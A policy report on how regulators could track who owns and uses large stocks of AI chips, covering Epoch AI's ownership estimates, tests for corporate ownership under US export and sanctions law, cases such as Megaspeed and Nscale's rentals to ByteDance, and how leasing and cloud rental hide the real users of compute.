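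Nuclear inspectors have the 1% problem as well. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need to make a first bomb. Japan's Rokkasho plant, which recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel, has a planned output of about 8 tonnes a year. A 1% measurement error there would come to 80 kg, ten times the amount needed for a first bomb. So the IAEA uses cameras, seals and frequent inspections at such plants in addition to the balance.

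A positive balance doesn't prove theft, either. In the early 1990s, about 70 kg of plutonium went unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, because it had stuck to the equipment. Chips left in a storeroom after a cancelled project could cause a similar false alarm.

Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant, which workers have to weigh and sample as powder and liquid. Chips are more like the finished fuel assemblies at a reactor, which are numbered and can be counted, so the count should match the records exactly. If every chip had a registered identifier, officials could list the identifiers of the 50,000 missing chips in the example and question each chip's last known holder. They would need statistics mainly for chips sold before the registry began, and for supply chains that don't report to it, such as Huawei's.

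### Epoch AI's public count

Without a registry, outsiders have to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. The most detailed public estimate is a database that Epoch AI launched in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI later calculated that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025, so these shares may already be well out of date.

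Epoch AI works from the top down, first estimating how many chips each designer has sold and then dividing them among the buyers. The second step is simple for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because until the end of 2025 nearly all of them stayed with the companies that designed them. That is changing now that Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026. Epoch AI doesn't count the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own.

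Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among owners because Nvidia has many more customers. It tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, but doesn't break the figure down by company. Epoch AI therefore uses estimates from financial analysts, who attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Epoch AI converts this to 21% of data-centre revenue, then raises its estimate of Microsoft's chip count by a few per cent because the biggest buyers pay less per chip.

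Epoch AI also checks the shares against what the companies say they spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13%.

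Even Nvidia doesn't know exactly where its chips go. Its annual report describes its revenue from customers who buy through intermediaries as "an estimation based upon multiple factors". A registry would record those purchases, so Nvidia would not have to estimate them.

More direct evidence exists for some owners. The table shows several of Epoch AI's figures, all for the end of 2025 except Tesla's, which is for September.

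| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | TPU sales and its estimated share of Nvidia's |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Analysts' estimates and its capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 781,000 | Electrical capacity of its data centres |
| xAI | About 550,000 | Capacity of its two main data centres |
| Tesla | 120,000 | Its own statement to investors |

CoreWeave publishes enough about itself for outsiders to estimate its chip total. At the end of 2024 it reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI used the increase over the previous year to work out that each H100 or H200 needed about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. CoreWeave then stopped reporting chip numbers but kept reporting megawatts, which reached 850 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the new chips were the same mix of models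 that Nvidia was selling to everyone else, apart from those made for China. This gave about 497,000 chips. Renting them out at typical prices would have brought in about $4.9 billion during the year, close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion.

### Error ranges and the "Other" category

Epoch AI runs a model thousands of times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Even for a company as well known as Google, the range for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread 280 times the 5,000 threshold. Epoch AI is most confident about its sales figures for Nvidia and least confident about those for Amazon's Trainium, for which it has little analyst coverage.

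The real uncertainty is probably larger than some of the ranges suggest. CoreWeave's range is only 758,000 to 805,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI got 734,000 when it checked the total by a second method, using the computing power per megawatt at the Abilene data centre. The two estimates differ by only 6%, which is close enough for most purposes. However, that difference is 47,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the threshold.

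Epoch AI puts computing power it can't assign to a particular owner into a category called "Other". Most of this is Nvidia hardware, and the category includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so "Other" should hold more than 3 million. That would be enough for more than 600 holders with 5,000 each.

Most of these owners are probably not hiding. Epoch AI thinks the most important are neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. There are at least dozens of them, and they may own more than half of the unassigned Nvidia hardware. Others are research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own use. About 15% of Nvidia's 2025 AI sales went to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United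 States support but companies mostly own. Many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the categories would count some chips twice. Most of the chips smuggled to China probably also came from this part of the market.

"Other" therefore differs from an unaccounted-for balance of chips that no holder has declared, because it also includes the chips of companies that would readily tell a regulator how many they own. An official could start by asking the neoclouds for their totals, and then see how many chips were left.

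Epoch AI also assigns ownership of chips informally, without a legal test. For example, it counts all the hardware at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. This is sensible for comparing the largest companies, but an official looking for a parent company behind five small ones would need to be stricter.

Researchers can check parts of this count against other public ones, but those don't list the missing owners. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records, of where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It estimated that about 72% of the computing power was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips. In the ownership database, Chinese companies hold just over 5%, perhaps partly because that figure leaves out smuggled chips.

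Epoch AI's list of large data centres doesn't name them either. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the list had more than 60 sites, some still under construction, which together had about 27% of the world's AI computing power. The average site had around 200,000 H100-equivalents, so a company with 5,000 would be far too small to appear.

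## Who counts as the owner

Officials can add up chips by owner only if they agree on what an owner is. The company named on the invoice, the company that runs the machines and the person who collects the profits could all reasonably claim to own the same chip. Epoch AI settles such cases informally, but a regulator that can fine companies for failing to report needs a written test. The choice of test can change both the owner and the country listed in the registry.

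### One data centre and its possible owners

In an invented example, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has 8,000 H100s, well above the search threshold of 5,000. Juniper Leasing, an Irish company that exists only to own these chips, bought them for about $250 million, borrowing $200 million of that from a bank in New York. The chips are the collateral, so the bank can seize and sell them if Juniper stops paying. Financiers call a company like Juniper a special-purpose vehicle, and use it to keep one project's debts separate from their other business. A charitable trust in Dublin holds Juniper's shares, as is common for Irish vehicles, so an official who traces the shareholders will reach a trustee with no interest in AI.

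Maple Cloud, a Malaysian company, leases the chips from Juniper for five years, runs the data centre and rents out the computing power. Poplar Holdings in Singapore owns all of Maple's shares. Linden Technology of Shenzhen owns 45% of Poplar, Ms Tan, a Singaporean investor, owns 30%, and dozens of small investors own the other 25%. The shareholders have agreed that Linden appoints three of Poplar's five directors. Linden's founder, Mr Chen, owns 80% of Linden.

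| Test | Result | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Juniper Leasing | Ireland |
| Claim on the collateral | The bank | United States |
| Lease | Maple Cloud | Malaysia |
| Operator's headquarters | Maple's head office in Kuala Lumpur | Malaysia |
| Beneficial owners of Maple, at 25% or more | Mr Chen and Ms Tan | China and Singapore |
| Ultimate parent of Maple, by majority of shares | Poplar Holdings | Singapore |
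| Ultimate parent of Maple, by control of the board | Linden Technology | China |

Beneficial owners are the people behind a company, and many laws count anyone who holds about 25% or more of its shares, directly or through other companies. Mr Chen holds no shares directly in Maple or Poplar, but he owns 80% of Linden, which owns 45% of Poplar, so he qualifies with an indirect holding of 36%. Which company is the ultimate parent depends on how the term is defined. Under a test based on shares it is Poplar, because nobody holds more than half of Poplar's shares, while under a test based on control it is Linden, which chooses most of Poplar's directors.

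The lessee and whoever controls it matter most when looking for organisations that could train a powerful model. Juniper can't use the chips while the lease runs. It might own chips in ten data centres with ten unrelated operators, and a search by legal title would flag it as one huge holder. Missing a large lessee is a more serious mistake. If Maple leased 4,000 chips from each of five vehicles, it would have 20,000 chips, but none of the five title holders would reach the threshold and Maple wouldn't appear in the search.

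A registry could avoid both mistakes by recording the title holder and the lessee separately. It should probably record lenders too, because a default could move thousands of chips to a new holder at short notice. Some of this information is already public, because American lenders normally protect their claim to collateral by filing a searchable notice with a state office. The notice names the borrower, though it may describe the collateral only as "all assets".

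Such arrangements are common. CoreWeave announced in 2023 that it had raised $2.3 billion of debt with its Nvidia chips as collateral. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that xAI was raising about $20 billion for a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. Some leases are really sales on credit. If the lessee can't cancel and may keep the chips for a dollar at the end, American commercial law generally treats the lessor as a lender. A registry that followed the contract's wording would wrongly list that lessor as the owner.

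### The American headquarters test

Since 17 November 2023, US export law has required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a buyer elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. A test based on where a company is registered would be much easier to escape. Alibaba, for example, has its headquarters in Hangzhou but is registered in the Cayman Islands.

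For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, traces the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, and BIS moved the headquarters test for those chips into the same part of the regulations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether BIS had also dropped the older test.

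The announcement was only a press release. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain that BIS had promised to rescind the Diffusion Rule formally by regulation and to replace it, but had issued no replacement by June 2026. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release counted as a rule, so it couldn't formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The finding had little practical effect because the office can't force BIS to enforce anything, but it added to the confusion.

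BIS told the exporters that the test still applied. The test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. Exporters still needed a licence to send chips anywhere outside the United States if the chips were for a company with a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent.

Chinese companies may have acquired many chips in the meantime. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a single unnamed person in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands, which would be comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. Server makers and distributors may not have received such a letter.

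BIS lets "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise comply with export law keep using and servicing those chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS didn't define "bona fide operators". The guidance also doesn't define an ultimate parent, so an exporter who looked into Maple Cloud would have to decide whether Linden's 45% and its three directors were enough to make Linden the ultimate parent.

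In November 2026, BIS extended the same test to the customers of foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power. Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. Exporters must report the exempt sales to BIS. Because a US parent can exempt a sale from licensing, buyers have a reason to present their corporate family favourably.

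Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, face a similar problem. When the May guidance came out, former State Department official Chris McGuire objected that TSMC no longer had to check carefully whether a customer was a shell for a Chinese company. BIS responded to at least part of this objection in November by narrowing the ways a foundry can show that an unapproved designer's chips are not subject to control.

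### Percentage tests

Sanctions law uses an ownership threshold instead. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, automatically extends its restrictions to any company in which sanctioned people or companies together own 50% or more. It applies the rule one level at a time. If a sanctioned person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then both A and B are under sanctions, even though multiplying the stakes would give the person only 25% of B.

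BIS planned to do the same for its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. Its 50% Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended those restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, amid a trade truce with China. It has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reported and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) confirms. Until then, exporters mainly have to watch for the exact names on the list.

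The next table applies both kinds of test to different versions of Poplar Holdings. The Chinese owners are on the relevant list in every row but the first.

| Who owns Poplar | Headquarters and parent test | 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linden owns 100%, but is on no list | Licence needed | No restriction |
| Linden owns 45% and appoints most directors | Licence needed if control makes Linden the parent | No restriction |
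| Linden owns 30% and an unrelated Chinese company owns 25% | Probably no licence needed | Restricted, because the stakes add up to 55% |
| Mr Chen personally owns 100% | Probably no licence needed | Restricted |

A 50% rule is easy to apply once an official knows the shareholdings, but easy to avoid. An owner can sell 1% to a friend and keep control through the board, a veto or a loan that the company could never repay. British and EU sanctions partly address this by counting control as well as shares, but officials then have to prove control case by case. A 50% rule also doesn't cover an owner who isn't on a list.

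The headquarters test needs no list, so it is much better suited to buyers nobody has heard of. Its weakness is that it depends on there being a parent company. If Mr Chen owns Poplar himself, Poplar has no parent, and its own headquarters are in Singapore. BIS could argue that Poplar is run from Mr Chen's office in Shenzhen and so has its headquarters there, but it would need evidence of who makes the decisions.

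The headquarters test also covers companies that few people would suspect. Volvo Cars is headquartered in Gothenburg, but its majority owner is Geely of Hangzhou, so an exporter would presumably need a licence to send it H100s. Such broad coverage may be acceptable in a licensing rule, since BIS can approve the harmless cases. A registry has less need to choose a single test, because it could record shareholdings, voting rights and the power to appoint directors, and regulators could then apply the test in each law.

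### Registers of company owners

Officials would have to get much of this information from registers of company owners, which are inadequate. The United States nearly had a comprehensive one. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to name their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected more than 30 million companies to file. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state.

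This exemption covers the most obvious way for a foreign owner to buy chips in America, which is to form a new American company. Delaware, where many businesses incorporate, doesn't require companies to say who their shareholders are. Stock-market rules generally require investors to disclose holdings above 5%, but only in listed companies. The FinCEN database was never open to the public, though national-security and law-enforcement agencies could request access.

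European countries have kept their registers of companies' beneficial owners but mostly closed them to the public. EU law required every member state to set one up, and a 2018 directive gave everyone access. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access as too great an intrusion on privacy, and several countries shut their registers' websites within days. A 2024 directive gives access to the authorities that fight money laundering, and to journalists, campaigners and others who can show a legitimate interest. A chip regulator would probably need its own right of access, since lawmakers wrote the rules for other agencies.

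From July 2027, a single EU regulation will define a beneficial owner as someone who owns at least 25% of a company or controls it by other means. Stakes are multiplied along each chain of ownership and the results are added together, which gives Mr Chen 36% of Maple. If he reduced his holding in Linden to 50%, his share of Maple would fall to 22.5%, and he would be a beneficial owner only if officials could show that he controlled Maple.

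Britain's register is still free for anyone to search. It lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who can appoint most of its board. For years Companies House, which runs the register, accepted almost anything companies submitted, and it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities only in November 2025. Verification confirms that a named person exists, but that person may still be a stand-in for the real owner. Singapore, where many Asian data-centre companies have their headquarters, also collects the names of companies' controllers, but only its own authorities can see them.

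A chip registry could ask anyone registering a large holding to name their ultimate parent and beneficial owners, and to report any change within a few weeks. Reports of changes are important because a company's owners can change without any chips moving. If Linden bought out Poplar's other shareholders, the 8,000 chips would stay in Johor under Maple's name, and a registry that recorded only chip sales would show no change.

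### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is the best-known case of disputed ownership. According to Tom's Hardware, it began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. It bought its chips through Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese technology company Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described Megaspeed as a little-known company that had close ties to Chinese technology firms and had been poised to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology within a year.

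Later figures were higher. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. If each chip was roughly as fast as an H100, Megaspeed had 27 times the threshold of 5,000. Officials could have noticed a buyer of that size without a registry, but they would have needed one to know where the chips were and who was behind the buyer.

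C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates smuggling through public records, reported that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. That phrase leaves open whether any of them controls the company. Nvidia's spokesperson said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that people outside China owned and ran it entirely. Both statements could be true, because shareholders are only the first layer of ownership. A Singaporean holding company would count as a non-Chinese shareholder even if someone in Shenzhen controlled it.

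Who counts as the owner affects which sales were legal. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, every shipment of advanced chips to Megaspeed since November 2023 needed a licence. If not, the headquarters test didn't apply, and Megaspeed could rent the chips to Chinese customers from data centres outside China. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, it rented capacity to Alibaba at many sites in Southeast Asia, which Nvidia's spokesperson described as a permitted cloud service.

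A company's ownership does not establish whether its chips physically went to China, since a company with no Chinese owners could smuggle chips there and a Chinese subsidiary could keep all of its chips in Malaysia. Reports that Megaspeed diverted chips rest largely on the shortfall of chips in its data centres, and installation delays could explain part of that shortfall.

US officials have confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed, but not that it diverted chips. According to a joint statement of 16 November by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took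 the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers only to crimes that "may have occurred".

The handover is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, summarises a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official. The agents declined to meet him. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The two departments' statement a week later promised to correct inaccurate reporting but didn't mention the emails.

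Nvidia's position became more cautious in December 2026. On 1 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and promised to keep investigating. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noted that the quoted sentence would still be true if investigators proved diversion.

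Between the two statements, Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from House investigators. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Meeks's statement, as quoted in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, doesn't link those chips to Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority said Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Nvidia said it had acted voluntarily in June 2025, because Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and BIS had sent no letter requiring a licence for it.

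### Two Californian customers

Chinese ownership can be just as hard to spot inside the United States. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two of Nvidia's Californian customers as Chinese-owned. C4ADS had examined corporate filings for CBS, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026).

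One of the customers is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Nvidia's filings record its purchases as sales to an American company. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock market. ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the CBS investigation, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), adds that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to advanced chips. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

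RiCloud also shows how a lease can make it harder to identify the owner. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small Taiwanese whisky importer that was moving into AI. At the usual eight chips a server, that makes 2,400 chips, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents if each counts as 2.5. Agencia earned $609,000 in 2025. It made its data-centre commitments after Li Qiang, the chairman of RiCloud's parent, Yuxing, became Agencia's chairman too. A registry might list the same servers under a Californian owner, a Taiwanese lessee or a Chinese ultimate parent. The shared chairman would be a good reason to look at all three together, though it doesn't prove that one company controls the others.

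The other customer is Aivres, which supplied Megaspeed. It used to be called Inspur, like its parent, and changed its name after the US government put Inspur companies in China on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself isn't on the list and remains an "elite" Nvidia partner. A New York Times analysis of trade records found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Officials who matched holders by registration number would probably still recognize Aivres after the name change, but they would miss it if they only checked a list of forbidden names.

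Neither company needed an export licence to take delivery in California. BIS's headquarters test covers destinations outside the United States, and the suspended 50% rule is also part of export law. A licence is needed only when someone sends the chips abroad, and BIS then looks mainly at who will receive them. Until then, a Chinese-owned company in California can build up a large stock of AI chips without telling BIS who its parent is.

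## How computing power changes hands while the chips stay put

A company can use thousands of AI chips by renting them. The chips stay in the same building under the same owner's name, so the rental wouldn't appear even in a perfect registry of owners.

Renting is also far cheaper than buying for a single project. According to Epoch AI, an H100 on a one-year rental cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, a company would pay about $9 million to rent 5,000 H100s for a month, long enough to reach the European limit of 10^25 operations. Buying them would cost more than $150 million.

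### Renting by the hour, by the year and by the building

The simplest arrangement is on-demand rental. A customer opens an account with a provider, enters a payment card and starts a virtual machine, which is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer, often with up to eight AI chips. The customer pays until they shut the machine down. They choose the software and data but not the physical chips, which the provider assigns and may change the next day. An ownership registry would record none of this, and even the provider may know little more about the customer than the name on the account and the card, though its bills show how much each account used.

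On-demand rental suits small jobs, because providers usually limit how many chips a new customer can start, and chips may not be available when the customer wants them. Anyone planning a large training run therefore reserves capacity by agreeing to pay for a fixed number of chips for months or years, whether or not they are busy. In return, the customer gets a lower price and, on request, chips that sit together on a fast network. As with on-demand rental, the registry entry doesn't change. A provider that depends on years of payments normally signs a contract with a named company and checks that it can pay. The provider therefore knows its customer better than an on-demand provider does, although the company that signs may be a little-known subsidiary.

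The largest customers rent whole clusters for years at a time. The provider supplies power, cooling and repairs, and the customer's engineers decide what every chip does. The customer can do almost anything an owner could except sell the chips. The provider and its lenders know who the customer is.

Whether a registry would list that tenant depends on the type of contract. Maple Cloud, the invented Malaysian operator, leased its 8,000 chips from Juniper, so a registry that records lessees would include it. If Maple had bought a cloud service that ran on the same chips, it could have used them in the same way without any lease to report. A company could choose that kind of contract simply to stay off the registry.

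### Resellers and finished models

A reseller rents compute from a provider and rents it out to others, perhaps with extra software or in smaller amounts. The final customer has about as much control over the compute as if it had rented directly from the provider. But the provider's records list only the reseller, which may be the only company that knows who the final customer is. If the capacity passes through two resellers, the first may not know either. Resellers don't need to own any chips, so neither they nor their customers would appear in an ownership registry.

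Some resellers are very large companies. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Microsoft is listed as the user of Nscale's chips at Sines in Portugal, but its customers may be running some of the computations there.

Most people who use AI never rent a chip. They send questions to a finished model and get answers through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program use another. These users control what they ask and a few settings, but they can't copy the model or use the chips to train a different one from scratch. The company that runs the service has their account details, which may be just an email address if the service is free. An ownership registry wouldn't list these users, and it doesn't need to, because millions of them share the same chips and none could train a large model this way.

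Deciding whom to count is harder when a cloud company runs another company's model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that this may take up to about a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own rented fleet. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. Anthropic does pay for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models, so Epoch AI includes them, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. A regulator looking for developers would probably do better to ask who could switch the chips to training than who pays for them. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not be able to switch chips that a cloud company operates.

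### Two providers and two labs

In this invented example, Cloud X owns 100,000 H100s. It rents 60,000 to lab A and 5,000 to lab B through a reseller, and keeps 35,000 for its own work. Provider Y owns 20,000 H100s and rents them all to lab A.

| Organisation | Chips owned | Chips used |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud X | 100,000 | 35,000 |
| Provider Y | 20,000 | 0 |
| Lab A | 0 | 80,000 |
| Lab B | 0 | 5,000 |
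| **Total** | **120,000** | **120,000** |

Lab A is the largest user, but it doesn't appear in the ownership records. Using only the chips it rents from X, running at 40% of full speed, it could reach California's limit of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. Officials who searched the registry for developers that had failed to declare themselves would miss both lab A and lab B.

The records also make companies that rent out chips look like AI developers. Provider Y has 20,000 chips, four times the search threshold, so officials would flag it, but it trains no models. Cloud X does train models, but on only about a third of the chips listed under its name. Mistaking Y for a developer is less serious than missing lab A, because a phone call to Y would probably clear it up. The mistake would matter more if a law put safety duties on large owners, since Y would have to assess the risks of models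 it had never seen.

More inspections wouldn't correct either error, because every entry in the registry is true and inspectors would find all 120,000 chips where they should be. The registry also wouldn't change if lab A's contract with X ended on a Friday and lab B took over the 60,000 chips on the Monday, leaving B with 65,000 and A with 20,000.

Officials could ask owners X and Y who their customers are. X would name lab A, with 60,000 chips, and the reseller, with 5,000. Y would name lab A, with 20,000. Officials would have to combine the two answers to learn that lab A uses 80,000 chips, and they wouldn't learn about lab B until the reseller named its customers too.

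### Developers that own few chips

The invented example resembles the real industry, in which most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). The next table compares Epoch AI's estimates of use at the end of 2025 with its estimates of ownership, both in millions of H100-equivalents. Brackets show 90% ranges for the use estimates.

| Developer | Used by the developer | Owned by the developer or its parent |
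|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | About 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | About 0.55 |

Google is far ahead in ownership, but OpenAI may have used slightly more compute than Google's own AI lab. The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outsiders and sells access to Google's models. Much of the rest runs services such as recommendations. Installation delays also exaggerate the gap between the columns somewhat. Allowing three months for them would reduce Google's total to about 4 million.

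Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to developing AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, SpaceX also began renting out compute. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which it said had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). xAI gave the same number of chips. Epoch AI's timeline of the site lists 276,000 H100-equivalents both before the deal and after 1 June, when Epoch AI assumes Anthropic started work there. That is nearly half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, and it passed to a competitor while the chips' owner stayed the same.

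Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion.

Some chip owners build data centers for a particular customer. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the main one, because Amazon is widely reported to have built the campus for Anthropic. An ownership registry would list all these chips under Amazon.

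Larger deals are on the way. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, which would make up most of the $455 billion in future business that Oracle reported in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The deal runs for five years from 2027, according to TechSpot, or about $60 billion a year. At $2.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that yearly sum would rent about 2.7 million of them around the clock, well above OpenAI's total use at the end of 2025. The actual number will probably be higher, since computing power keeps getting cheaper.

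Regulators couldn't simply replace the ownership list with a list of contracts, because some contracts are for data centres that don't exist yet. Nscale, a British neocloud, had $103.4 billion of contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic in November 2026. But the $44.6 billion project for Anthropic still lacked financing, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Counting that project as Anthropic's computing power would include chips whose purchase hadn't been financed.

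Chipmakers learn about these users only indirectly. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had brought it a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in similar words.

### Chinese developers' rentals abroad

A Chinese developer has another reason to rent chips. Under BIS's headquarters test, a company based in China needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for a data centre in Europe. Until November 2026, it could rent the same chips there without a licence.

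*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes how Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, rented capacity from the British company Nscale at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The contract covered 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 5,800 H100-equivalents if each counts as 2.5. This rental alone would have put ByteDance over the 5,000 threshold, but a chip registry would have shown only that Nscale had chips in Norway.

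The rental became public because Nscale wanted to sell shares in New York. In its prospectus, filed in September 2026, Nscale warned investors that it depended on a few large customers but didn't name the biggest. A supporting document, the agreement for a $105 million loan to finance the chips, mentioned a cloud contract with Spring. Neither document mentioned ByteDance. The Financial Times linked Spring to ByteDance and reported that the arrangement was legal. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

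An official with access to both the registry and the loan agreement would still have needed to find out who owned Spring, which Nscale presumably knew. Most companies that rent out chips aren't preparing to sell shares in America, though, so they have no reason to publish their loan agreements.

Nscale has since made more such deals. By 1 December 2026, it had agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent plans to use about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. The agreements are at different stages, so not all of this capacity is in use.

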